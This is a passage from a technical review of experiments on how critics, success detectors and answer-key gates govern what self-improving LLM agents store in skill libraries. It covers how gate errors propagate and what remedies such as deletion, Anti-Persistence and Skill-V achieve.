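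The tests also included critics from other companies. On mathematics, where these critics solved between 8% and 21% of the questions, their AUC ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, where they solved 33% to 80%, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. This pattern supports the idea that a critic needs competence, but the exact limit is less certain because four of the twelve results exceed the value the formula gives. All twelve are comparisons across questions, and the effect of difficulty is large enough to explain the two excesses on factual questions. Some critics also cleared the threshold and still failed. MiMo-7B, a small model from Xiaomi, solved 42% of the GPQA questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but its AUC was 0.47.

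A published benchmark score is a poor substitute for measuring competence. Sonnet correctly answered 84.0% of the GPQA questions it finished within its word budget. Its score fell to 62.6% when unfinished questions were counted as failures, and it was 54.7% on a newer, less familiar set of similar questions. The limit on AUC would be 0.89 using the highest of these values and 0.70 using the lowest.

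### Letting the critic decide

In a second stage, Chen and colleagues varied which gate made the decisions, while keeping the agent and the program that wrote the revisions the same. A critic "passed the screen" if the confidence interval for its within-question AUC lay above 0.5. They used the answer key to compute all the final scores and the error rates of the other gates.

| Task | Gate | AUC | Final score | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
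|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | – | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Factual questions | Critic that passed the screen | 0.735 | 82.5% | 0% | 44% |
| Factual questions | Critic that failed the screen | 0.620 | 84.2% | 33% | 33% |
| Factual questions | Random | – | 87.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | – | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Critic that failed the screen | 0.425 | 23.8% | 50% | 50% |
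| Mathematics | Random | – | 35.0% | 25% | 25% |

The critic that passed the screen never admitted a harmful revision, but it rejected so many improvements that it finished below the random gate and slightly below the critic that had failed the screen. Chen and colleagues conclude that the screen predicts which kind of mistake a critic will make, but not how well the agent will ultimately do.

The scores for factual questions are averages of three runs, and the scores for mathematics are averages of two. The three runs with the better critic ended between 80.0% and 85.0%, and the runs with the random gate ended between 82.5% and 92.5%, so the order of the two gates could easily change with more runs. The error rates are reported without the number of decisions, and values such as 25%, 33% and 50% are consistent with only a handful of decisions. The gates were also tested on different candidates,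 because each revision builds on what the gate accepted before.

The random gate finished only 3.3 points behind the answer key on factual questions and 1.3 points behind on mathematics, partly because the choice of gate hardly mattered. Most revisions must have been harmless, or later revisions must have made up for the bad ones. On mathematics, however, the critic finished 11 points below random. Its two runs ended at 22.5% and 25.0%, and the two random runs at 32.5% and 37.5%. The critic's AUC below 0.5 means that it tended to prefer wrong answers, so unlike the random gate, it may have systematically led the agent away from improvement.

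### Measuring the strength of a gate

In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) propose a different measure of a gate's quality, the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and those of a reference check. They work at Uniphore, a software company whose platform automatically revises its own agents using records of their work. The correlation is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for a gate that always returns the same verdict, and negative for a gate that is wrong more often than expected by chance. The critic on τ-bench could have reached 84% accuracy by rejecting everything, but its correlation would then have been 0.

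They tested a language-model critic on 80 attempts at airline tasks from τ²-bench, where a check of the final database served as the main reference. The critic approved 30 of the 38 successes and 4 of the 42 failures. To calculate its strength, multiply the two counts of correct verdicts, subtract the product of the two counts of wrong ones, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals (approvals, rejections, successes and failures):

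(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) = 0.70.

The 80 attempts came from only 20 tasks, with four attempts at each. All four false approvals came from one task, and the eight false rejections came from two others, so the critic made the same mistake every time it saw one of these tasks. Counting by task, Wang and Qi estimate that the true strength is between 0.36 and 1.00. They calculate that a tester would need about 59 different failed tasks, with no false approvals, to show that a critic approves at most 5% of failures.

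With errors this repetitive, retrying would let few additional bad skills into a library and rescue few good ones. Three tasks are too few to say how typical this is.

Gates with similar strength scores can also differ in which errors they make. A program that compared the agent's actions with a reference list scored 0.67, almost the same as the critic. But it approved 21% of failures and rejected 12% of successes, while the critic approved 10% of failures and rejected 21% of successes. Because false approvals let worse changes through, Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on their rate.

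### A gate that stopped responding

Wang and Qi also found a faulty gate on their own platform. Before the platform retrained a model, a language-model critic scored the variety of the training examples from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to reward sets drawn from many tasks and penalise sets dominated by a few. The company had assumed the critic worked because it always returned a score.

The researchers gave the critic training sets in which the largest task supplied from a third to more than four-fifths of the examples. In the configuration the company was using, the critic returned 0.250 all 40 times. It also returned 0.250 when they deleted every mention of imbalance from its input. Nine of the 37 configurations gave the same score at every level of imbalance. All nine used Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested. Two larger models responded to imbalance when given identical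 inputs.

A gate that always gives the same score admits everything or nothing, depending on the threshold, and produces no error message. Wang and Qi suggest two inexpensive tests. The first is to remove the property the gate should measure and see whether the score changes, which took them 40 calls. The second is to check that the technical settings the gate relies on have taken effect. Three of their settings had not. In one case, the company's own software forwarded requests for a fixed output format but left out the format.

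Rewording the instruction fixed the problem. When the prompt stated that a set with more than half its examples from one task must score at most 0.10, the critic complied in all 30 matched runs, compared with none under the old wording. This gate screened training data rather than skills, but a critic that scores skills could fail in the same way.

### Corrupting a good gate on purpose

A more controlled approach starts with correct verdicts and corrupts some of them. Wang and Qi did this with eight versions of an agent's instructions, some written by their platform and others made by deleting a section. A gate picked the version with the best score on 30 training tasks, and they tested that version on 20 other tasks. With a fifth of the verdicts flipped at random, the gate's strength fell to 0.60, but the chosen version was only 0.3 percentage points worse than the one picked with correct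 verdicts. With half the verdicts flipped, the gate was choosing at random and the loss rose to 6.7 points. The trend was not statistically significant, and Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks to confirm it. They found no trend on a second group of tasks, set in a shop.

In *FlowEvo*, randomly flipping a fifth of the labels lowered the success rate on 134 household tasks from 85.6% to 83.8%. Storing procedures without requiring success lowered it from 85.6% to 84.1%.

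In *HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026), an agent extracts written skills from every attempt, turning successes into strategies to follow and failures into mistakes to avoid. In the main experiments, a comparison with the correct answer decided which attempts were successes. A variant replaced this check with a critic: the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, judged its own attempts without seeing the answer. If the agent labels a failed attempt a success, it can record the mistake as a strategy to follow.

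Xu and colleagues report that the agent kept between 88% and 97% of its success rate with self-judging. These percentages understate the harm because the agent already succeeds on many tasks with no stored skills. The table therefore compares each loss with the benefit of having the library.

| System and tasks | Change to the gate | Without a library | Original gate | Changed gate | Share of the benefit lost |
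|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowEvo, household tasks | 20% of labels flipped | 33.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 3% |
| FlowEvo, household tasks | Success not required | 33.6% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 3% |
| HyperSkill, xBench | Agent judges itself | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| HyperSkill, GAIA | Agent judges itself | 32.7% | 44.2% | 38.9% | 47% |
| HyperSkill, WebWalkerQA | Agent judges itself | 46.5% | 51.2% | 47.3% | 82% |

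The three HyperSkill benchmarks test agents on research and web-browsing questions. On WebWalkerQA, self-judging lowered the score by 3.9 points, leaving only 0.9 points of the library's benefit.

### Why the losses were small

**Random errors are less harmful than systematic ones.** Suppose a gate compares two versions of a skill over many attempts, and version A succeeds 50% of the time while version B succeeds 40% of the time. If the gate flips 20% of its verdicts at random, A appears to succeed 50% of the time and B 44%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but A still leads on average. If a critic instead judges A perfectly but approves a third of B's failures, perhaps because B reports success more confidently, B appears to succeed 60% of the time and wins. This critic is wrong on only 10% of all attempts, half the random gate's error rate. Language models still learned mathematics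 despite random flips for the same reason.

FlowEvo and the controlled test by Wang and Qi both used random flips, so they probably understate the harm that a real critic with the same error rate would do. HyperSkill used a real critic and lost a larger share of its benefit. The systems and tasks differ too much to attribute the larger loss to the kind of error alone, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often the agent misjudged itself.

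**A successful agent produces few bad candidates.** At FlowEvo's success rate of 85.6%, failures make up only about 4% of what passes a gate that flips a fifth of its labels. Early in a run the share would be higher, reaching a third at the 34% success rate of an agent without stored skills. The early period matters most, since in one run FlowEvo stored five of its six learned procedures within the first 28 tasks. Each procedure covered one of six recurring types of task, so the gate made few decisions with lasting consequences. FlowEvo also checked candidates in ways that the flipped labels did not affect, such as replaying them where possible.

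**Later checks can undo the gate's mistakes.** The FlowEvo paper attributes the system's tolerance of label noise to a later comparison of episodes with and without a skill. With correct labels, this comparison and the other maintenance added 5 points to the success rate. The comparison plausibly explains why flipped labels caused only a small loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because no run combined flipped labels with the maintenance switched off.

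Later checks help only if they are more reliable than the gate. HyperSkill deletes a skill that the agent has retrieved at least three times with poor results, but when the agent judges itself, those results presumably come from the same faulty judgements. Xu and colleagues instead attribute their modest losses to their system's preference for skills that appear in several relevant past attempts, which should reduce the effect of an occasional wrong label. With GPT-4o, however, the system looked up only two past attempts and two related steps for each task, which probably left few attempts to average over.

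**The experiments were too small to rule out larger losses.** Each household task counts for 0.7 percentage points, so FlowEvo completed only two or three fewer tasks per run with flipped labels. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with correct labels, which was 3.8 points, so the true loss could be zero or several times larger. The losses in HyperSkill amount to between two and nine tasks per benchmark, and HyperSkill presented the tasks in only one order. A different order would give the agent different skills early on and could change the result.

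**The candidates were often similar.** A gate that chooses at random loses, on average, the difference between the best candidate and the average one. For the eight sets of instructions that Wang and Qi tested, that difference was 6.9 points, so random corruption could not have lowered the average score by more than that. For the shop tasks it was slightly negative, so even a perfect gate would have gained nothing on the test tasks. The small difference between the answer key and the random gate in Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggests that the candidates were similar. A researcher should check that a strong gate would have improved the results before concluding that a weak one is safe.

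### When the gate mattered more

Two other systems did perform much worse without a gate. The skills in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) are small programs that intervene when an agent is about to repeat a mistake, for instance by replacing a hasty final answer with another search. A language model proposes new skills based on the agent's failures. Each candidate must run correctly and pass a review by another language model.

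| How the skill library changed | Average score on web-search questions |
|---|---|
| No new skills | 59.3% |
| New skills, both filters | 60.3% |
| New skills, test run only | 48.8% |
| New skills, language-model review only | 47.2% |
| New skills, no filter | 36.3% |

Adding skills without a filter lowered the agent's performance by 23 points, while adding them with both filters raised it by one. Either filter alone let through enough bad skills to leave the agent more than 10 points below where it would have been with no new skills. These candidates came from failures, so a larger share of them were probably unsound than in FlowEvo, which learned from completed tasks. The programs also change the agent's next action directly, whereas an agent can ignore bad written advice. But the agent's model was being trained on the resulting attempts at the same time, so the drops may reflect a worse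 model as well as a worse library.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* kept the model fixed and let an agent collect written skills over five rounds of computer tasks. Without a gate, performance rose until the third round and then fell, finishing only 2 points above the first round. With a gate, it finished 10 points above the best ungated round. The gate also kept the active library about five times smaller, so part of the benefit could come from a shorter prompt rather than from better skills.

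A gate can contribute more than its verdicts. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent learned to use five websites with the help of a critic. Replacing the critic with the benchmark's official success and failure labels lowered the success rate on all five sites, by 1.8 to 8.5 points, even though those labels were the standard of success. The critic had also separated genuine successes from lucky ones and written a diagnosis of each attempt, and the agent lost both. As with the Voyager variant that ran without a critic, the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the verdicts.

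### Undoing a bad admission

A gate's mistakes do less harm when the agent's operators can easily reverse them. Wang and Qi compared two ways of undoing a change to an agent's instructions, one with a saved copy of the old version and one without. They ran the agent before the change and again after undoing it, and counted the tasks that had the same outcome both times.

Agents behave a little differently every time, so two runs of the unchanged agent agreed on 95% of the test tasks. Restoring the saved copy gave the same 95%. In the other method, the platform wrote new instructions to reverse the change without seeing the old ones. Its three attempts agreed with the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of the training tasks, compared with 98% for two runs of the unchanged agent. The gate rejected all three because they scored lower than the original. A platform in that position would have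 been left with the change it was trying to reverse. However, the three attempts were close variants of one another, so they test only one way of undoing a change.

Wang and Qi conclude that a platform should change an agent without human approval only if it keeps the old version and has measured the strength of its gate. They set no minimum strength, because the strength below which gates did harm varied with the number of attempts the gate averaged over. Keeping the old version is easy in a skill library, since each skill can be saved before it is replaced.

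Restoring a saved copy doesn't fix a customer's booking that went wrong in the meantime, or any later skills that the agent wrote with a faulty skill in view. Wang and Qi ran three admitted changes on all 50 airline tasks and found that each altered the outcome of about a quarter of them, compared with 8% between two runs of the unchanged agent. After allowing for that normal variation, the change altered the outcome of 17% of tasks. Twenty outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average success rate hardly moved. The other experiments on gates mostly report averages, which could hide changes of this kind.

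## Experiments that follow a stored error through later tasks

The gate experiments mostly compared average success rates, which show how much a weak gate reduces performance but not how a faulty skill leads to failures in later tasks. This can happen in three ways. An agent may retrieve the skill and copy its mistake. A success detector may mark an unfinished step as done, so that the next step starts too early. Or an agent may write a new skill from an attempt that the faulty skill guided, and repeat the mistake in the new one. The evidence is fairly solid for the first two, but much weaker for the third.

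### Copying a stored mistake

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store finished tasks with their solutions and look up the most similar ones for each new task. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans the path of a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on internet-connected devices from their network traffic. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

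The researchers varied only the rule for adding new records. The strictest rule required a record to match the known answer or, for the driving agent, to come close enough to the correct path.

| Rule for adding records | Success on hospital records | Success at driving | Success on network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
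| Add what a language-model critic approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what agrees with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents performed clearly worse when everything was added than when nothing was. The critic nearly doubled the success rate on hospital records, but the driving agent would have done better with no additions.

Comparing each store's growth with the number of tasks solved gives a rough minimum for how many failures the critic accepted. The hospital-records agent's store grew by 1,781 entries while the agent solved only about 750 tasks, so at least 58% of the additions were failures. For the other two agents, the same calculation gives at least roughly a quarter.

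The store for hospital records helped a lot even though it was made up mostly of failures. Its critic was the agent's own signal that it had finished, which probably kept out attempts that crashed or never reached an answer. Code that gives a wrong answer can also be mostly right and still make a useful example. The hospital agent looked up four examples per task, whereas the driving agent looked up one and had nothing to compare it with.

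Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to a tendency they call experience-following. The more a stored task resembles the new one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. As the store grows, the agent finds closer matches and copies their outputs more faithfully, whether or not those outputs are correct. The driving agent showed the same tendency when it ran on two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

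They then separated the effect of errors in the records from the effect of which records the agent retrieved. The driving agent received the same retrieved examples, but with the correct path in place of each stored one. At the start of the run, correct examples gave better results under every rule for adding records. When the agent added everything or relied on the critic, the disadvantage of using its own records kept growing. Under the strict rule the disadvantage shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the correct ones.

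This comparison is strong evidence of harm from direct reuse, because only the contents of the examples changed. The growing disadvantage is weaker evidence that errors led to further errors, because an agent that finds closer matches over time will copy more mistakes even if the share of faulty records stays constant. Another test showed that copying alone is enough to do harm. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting examples and let it store nothing new, its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks.

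### What deletion recovered

Xiong and colleagues next let the agents delete records. Under the most effective rule, an agent deleted a record after retrieving it about five times if the tasks that record had guided went badly on average. The judge that had admitted the records also rated how well those tasks went.

| Judge and deletion rule | Success on hospital records | Success at driving | Success on network attacks |
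|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Critic, deletion after poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Known answers, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Known answers, deletion after poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

When the answers were known, deletion helped all three agents. But the strict rule had already kept most failures out, so the deleted records were mostly correct solutions that made poor examples for similar tasks. In the hospital agent's store, the deleted records matched new tasks about as closely as the other records did, but the agent's output resembled them much less.

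Deletion recovered almost nothing in the critic's stores, although they contained many more false admissions. It raised the score on hospital records by less than a point and lowered the other two agents' scores by 3.0 and 7.6 points. A critic that approves a bad record can also approve the bad results that follow from it, and it can mark good results as failures and count them against a good record. Because the same judge evaluated both new records and later results in every run, the experiment doesn't show whether a reliable judge could clean up a store that a weak one had filled.

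A simpler rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved in the previous few hundred tasks. It shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered scores by more than 1.5 points. The agent evidently relied mostly on a small part of each store, and this uneven reuse makes an average value of the spread number R misleading.

### A harmful skill compared with no skill

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested whether a faulty skill is worse than no skill or only less useful than a good one. They used 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote pairs of skills in advance. Both skills in a pair had the same purpose, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model, then attempted the tasks with no skills, with the correct skills and with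 the incorrect ones.

The agent succeeded on 23% of tasks (about 7) without skills, 40% (about 12) with useful skills and 20% (about 6) with harmful ones. With harmful skills, it completed one fewer task than with no skills and six fewer than with useful ones.

A difference of one task in 30 is no evidence of harm. A difference of six is more suggestive, but even if every task solved with the harmful skills was also solved with the useful ones, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues report no uncertainty estimates. If the pattern held in a larger test, much of the harm from a false admission would come from displacing a good skill, at least for written advice that an agent can ignore. Xiong and colleagues' results show that storing failures can also make an agent perform worse than adding nothing, so the harm probably depends on how closely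 the agent follows what it retrieves.

### A false "done" in the middle of a task

A skill's formal definition includes a termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished. An error in this condition causes the next skill to start in a situation it was not meant for. For example, a robot that wrongly detects a cube in its gripper will carry the empty gripper to a cup.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies systems in which a vision-language model, the planner, breaks a task into short commands and a second model turns each command into movements. The designer can return control to the planner after a fixed time, 8 seconds in this study, or use a success detector that repeatedly checks whether the robot has completed the command. Hu and colleagues used a vision-language model as the detector and gave it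 both camera images and the simulator's information about the scene to make its verdicts as accurate as possible.

The table compares the two options on simulated table-top tasks, with 1,000 trials for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Fixed timer | Success detector |
|---|---|---|
| Short, such as putting a banana in a bowl | 75.8% | 74.7% |
| Long, such as putting three cubes in a cup | 52.4% | 57.4% |
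| Indirect, such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl" | 72.6% | 80.9% |

The researchers then corrupted the detector's verdicts with probability 10%, 30% or 50%. In some runs the corrupted verdicts falsely reported tasks as done, and in others they missed completions. At 10%, neither error hurt performance, which rose slightly. At the higher rates, false "done" verdicts reduced success drastically, while missed completions had a moderate effect.

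Hu and colleagues suggest that a false "done" makes the planner move on to a new command. A missed completion only delays the robot until the next check. If each check independently has a 50% chance of missing a completion, four checks in a row miss it only 6% of the time. But repeated checks also make a false "done" more likely. If the detector checks five times before the robot completes a command, it declares the command done too early 41% of the time with a 10% error rate per check, and 83% of the time with a 30% error rate. Similarly, repeated attempts at an impossible task gave an imperfect gate more chances to admit a bad skill.

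The planner can probably recover from an early "done", since a 41% chance of one caused no harm at the 10% error rate. The comparison with the timer also suggests this. A timer returns control before some commands are complete, yet it lowered performance by only about eight points at most. The planner observes the unfinished scene and can repeat the command. At higher error rates, there may be too many false verdicts to recover from within each trial's two-minute limit.

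The verdicts were corrupted independently at each check, which probably makes missed completions look less harmful than they are. Hu and colleagues note that a real detector may keep missing the same completion, so that a command runs for a very long time. In a separate test, they found that leaving the robot on one command too long significantly reduced performance. False "done" verdicts can also repeat. If a detector mistakes a cube on the rim of a cup for a cube inside it, it may give the same wrong verdict on the planner's second try. The two-stage robot task that succeeded only 20% of the time under RoboReward involved a real detector that made systematic mistakes like these.

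These experiments had no skill library. An agent that stored a procedure for every command marked "done" would also admit the unfinished ones.

### How an error gets into a new skill

A stored mistake can persist after the skill that contained it is gone, which Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty skill during a task, and the system records the attempt. A language model later writes a new skill from that record. Because the record includes the faulty actions, the new skill can contain the same mistake even if the model never sees the old skill.

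Suppose a household agent has stored the advice to put food on the table before heating it. The agent does so, then carries the food to the microwave, heats it and brings it back. The task succeeds, so a success detector that checks the result correctly approves it. A language model that summarises this success may then repeat the advice. Even a detector that judged every result correctly would not prevent this error, because the error is in the lesson drawn from the success.

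Wang and colleagues divide the process into three probabilities, all for a single occasion when the system writes a new skill. A flagged skill is one that their test marks as harmful.

- **Exposure (q)** is the probability that at least one of the records in use came from an attempt during which the agent had a flagged skill in its prompt.
- **Generation (α)** is the probability that the new skill is flagged, given exposure.
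- **Admission (η)** is the probability that the system stores the new skill, given exposure and a flag.

The probability of all three together is q × α × η. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the library would gain a flagged skill with a flagged ancestor on one occasion in ten. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability and doesn't assume independence.

Each probability corresponds to a possible repair. A system that never wrote skills from exposed records would have q = 0, and a gate that rejected every flagged candidate would have η = 0. The product differs from the spread number R because R counts the bad skills that one bad skill leads to, whereas α also includes mistakes that the language model would have made anyway. Wang and colleagues warn against reading α as a number of offspring or a rate of growth.

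### Flagged ancestors and flagged successors

To look for error reproduction in real runs, Wang and colleagues recorded which stored skills were in the agent's prompt during each attempt and which attempts contributed to each new skill. For each skill retrieved at least three times, they also compared the agent's success rate on test tasks where it retrieved the skill with its rate on those where it did not. They flagged the skill if the success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower with it.

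In most of the six settings examined, skills with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for the open model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but the researchers caution that the pattern does not establish a causal effect. They do not report how many skills are in each group or how they calculated the error bars, so even the size of the difference is uncertain. The group without flagged ancestors also includes skills whose ancestors were retrieved too few times to be tested.

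The flags are noisy too. A harmless skill used on tasks that the agent completes half the time has a 50% chance of being flagged after three retrievals, because one success or none falls below the limit. Random flags would tend to hide a real association, but differences in task difficulty could create a false one. If an agent retrieved a good skill mainly for hard tasks, the skill would be flagged because those tasks often fail. New skills written from those attempts would also suit hard tasks and be flagged for the same reason.

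A causal test could start with matched pairs like the ones in the AppWorld experiment. Researchers would randomly give an agent the correct or incorrect version of a skill, let it write new skills from its attempts, and check whether the same mistake came back. The AppWorld experiment measured how well the agent did with the skills but not what it would have learned from its attempts.

### Why deleting the first bad skill is not enough

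Deleting a bad skill removes only that entry. Any skills derived from it stay in the library, and so do the records of attempts it guided. In the household example, deleting the original advice would leave both the newer skill that repeats it and the record of food going to the table first. A language model could later read that record and write the advice a third time.

A more thorough deletion would also remove every descendant of a bad skill. To find them, the system would have to store, with every record, the names of the skills in the prompt at the time, as Wang and colleagues did for their analysis. But these names show only that a skill was in the agent's prompt, not that it affected the agent's actions. Deleting every descendant would remove good skills along with bad ones, and after many rounds a popular skill might be an ancestor of much of the library.

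Pruning skills by their results rarely helped in the same paper's experiments. An adapted version of AutoRefine removed the lowest-scoring fifth of the frequently used skills every second round. It did better than a library without pruning in one of six settings, equally well in one and worse in four. The two systems also retrieved and wrote skills differently, so pruning may not have caused the worse results.

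### Outcomes attached to the wrong attempt

An agent can also learn a bad skill from good records if the feedback belongs to a different attempt. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, built a benchmark that includes this fault as one of four kinds of noise. When results come back late and out of order, a system may attach them to the wrong attempts. The other three kinds are irrelevant additions to the user's request, misleading clutter among the files, and gaps in the record of the attempt.

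Yu and colleagues tested three methods of writing skills from experience, each with two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After learning, they froze the skills and tested them on new tasks without noise. Learning from clean records raised the average score by 4.8 points over an agent without skills. When some outcomes in the records were mismatched, the gain was only 1.7 points, or about 36% of the clean gain. They report the average loss as 4.4% of the whole score. Across the four kinds of noise, the agents kept between 25.5% and 42.1% of the clean gain.

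These losses are larger than FlowEvo's, which lost 3% of its benefit when experimenters flipped a fifth of its gate's labels. Where Yu and colleagues counted mismatched outcomes, the share was also close to a fifth or lower, at 21% for one method and 15% for another, and a mismatch that swaps one success for another doesn't change the verdict. However, those counts come from spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek, where mismatched outcomes did the least harm of the four kinds of noise. One of the two methods scored slightly higher with them (89.2%) than without them (88.3%). The larger losses on other tasks could reflect more mismatches or greater sensitivity to them.

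When mismatched feedback marks a successful attempt as a failure, a language model looks for a reason and may write a rule against a harmless step. A flipped label at a simple gate cannot introduce such a rule. In the cases that Yu and colleagues traced, proposed skills mixed useful content with unsupported corrections, some of them inferred from another attempt's feedback. The methods tested each revision as a whole, so an invented correction could enter the store together with useful advice. Test scores do not show how often this happened.

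Repeated learning made one kind of noise more harmful. After one pass through the training tasks, an agent that learned from clean spreadsheet tasks scored 85.0% and an agent that learned from noisy ones scored 76.3%. After three passes, the scores were 90.0% and 73.8%. Error reproduction could explain the wider gap, but so could repeated study of the same noisy tasks.

A stronger model reduced the damage. For one of the methods, the largest loss on spreadsheet tasks was 6.3 points with GPT-5.5, compared with 15.8 points with DeepSeek. All four kinds of noise still left the agent with a lower score than clean learning did.

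### Discarding guidance after each task

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, a system called Anti-Persistence, that stores only records of attempts and their outcomes, so derived skills never accumulate. When a new task arrives, the system may write guidance from similar records, and it discards that guidance afterwards.

The system chooses among four ways of using the records. It can show them to the agent unchanged, extract patterns of action from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or write warnings based on failures. To choose, it looks up the ten most similar past tasks and gives each option the score

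average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of past tasks it looked up and n is the number of those that used the option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the system made an extra model call to write guidance. Closer and more recent tasks count for more in the average. The second term favours options that the system has rarely tried, so that it doesn't settle on one too soon.

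The most informative experiment held this method of writing guidance fixed and varied whether the system stored the result. The last column shows an agent with no memory.

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% | 70.4% |
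| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% | 36.0% |

Discarding the guidance was better than storing it every time. With Llama, storing it eliminated the benefit of having a memory on household tasks and nearly all of the benefit on shopping tasks. With Qwen, storing it removed between an eighth and just over a third of the benefit. The benchmark itself supplied the outcome of each attempt, so these losses occurred without a critic approving failures.

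The experiment does not show that discarding guidance helped because it stopped errors from being repeated. Fresh guidance also fits the current task better than guidance written for an earlier one, and it leaves fewer old rules in the prompt to distract the agent. Either effect could explain the improvement. Errors can also still pass to later tasks indirectly, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Temporary guidance shapes the attempt, the system stores the attempt, and later guidance may draw on it.

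Across nine combinations of models and tasks, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, an agent that retrieved raw records averaged 53.5%, and one that retrieved only stored skills averaged 49.0%. Anti-Persistence made about 9.3 model calls per task, and the agent with raw records made 9.5. Retrieving raw records, with no selection among four options, therefore gave about two-fifths of Anti-Persistence's advantage over stored skills.

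A strict gate, in which GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before admission, recovered part of the loss from storing skills. It raised the stored-skills agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer lowered that system's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Neither change was reported with an uncertainty estimate.

Discarding procedures has two drawbacks that these experiments barely test. An agent that discards its procedures can't build larger programs out of them, as Voyager does. The method also still depends on correct verdicts about past attempts, because two of its four options learn from records marked as successes. If a critic marked those records, a false approval would turn a failed attempt into an example to follow, and the system would keep that record indefinitely.

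### Re-testing stored skills

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the library and tests its contents against new experience. Each skill has a purpose, a procedure, a version number and sometimes a rubric. The rubric states when the skill applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows it, such as a required step or the absence of a forbidden action. Some of the rubric's criteria are compulsory, and the others are weighted.

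After each attempt, Skill-V adds up the weights of the criteria that the attempt met, across all the skills that applied. The attempt passes if it met a large enough share and broke no required criterion. Skill-V then compares this verdict with the outcome from the environment. Some rubric may be too permissive if the attempt passed but the task failed, or too strict if the attempt broke the rubrics but the task succeeded. A language model proposes a change to the skill in question.

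The change takes effect only if, on stored past attempts, the new rubric disagrees with the outcomes no more often than the old one, rejects no more of the successes, and has at least as high an average accuracy on successes and failures. A change to a compulsory criterion must also improve at least one of these measures. The library keeps every version, so its operators can trace how a skill changed.

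Skill-V also filters out sound skills that don't suit the current task. A language model judges whether each retrieved skill applies, and the system drops a skill only if the model is confident that it doesn't. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that this filtering matters. Skills that an agent had learned from clean spreadsheet tasks raised its success rate on clean tasks from 79.6% to 90.0%, but lowered its success rate on requests with irrelevant additions from 83.8% to 77.5%.

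Skill-V completed 95.3% of household tasks and 85.9% of shopping tasks, with a smaller library than systems that mainly add skills. But the agent's model was also being trained with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these results how much the re-testing contributed. Ma and colleagues also say that revisions did not worsen performance on past evidence, but the acceptance rule already ensures this for the rubrics.

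The re-testing does not cover new skills when they are first admitted, which is when a faulty one would enter the library. After a failed task, a language model writes a new skill that the agent can use immediately, but Skill-V has nothing to test until the skill has a rubric. When a revision changes the procedure as well as the rubric, replaying old attempts checks only whether the rubric sorts them correctly. Those attempts followed older instructions, so they cannot show whether the new procedure works.

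Judging only the outcome of a whole attempt also makes it hard to find the skill at fault. If three skills guided a failed attempt, any of them, or none, may have caused the failure. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the disagreement only as a reason to propose a change. Revisions must preserve a skill's original purpose, and the update step can add or revise skills but not delete them. A skill with a mistaken purpose could therefore gain an accurate rubric and stay in the library.

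## Audits, case reports and surveys of skill libraries

In an audit, researchers let an agent fill its skill library as usual, then check which entries came from failed attempts. A case report examines a single entry in the same way, along with the tasks that used it. Controlled experiments instead start with a known fault and follow its effects.

### How many stored lessons came from failures

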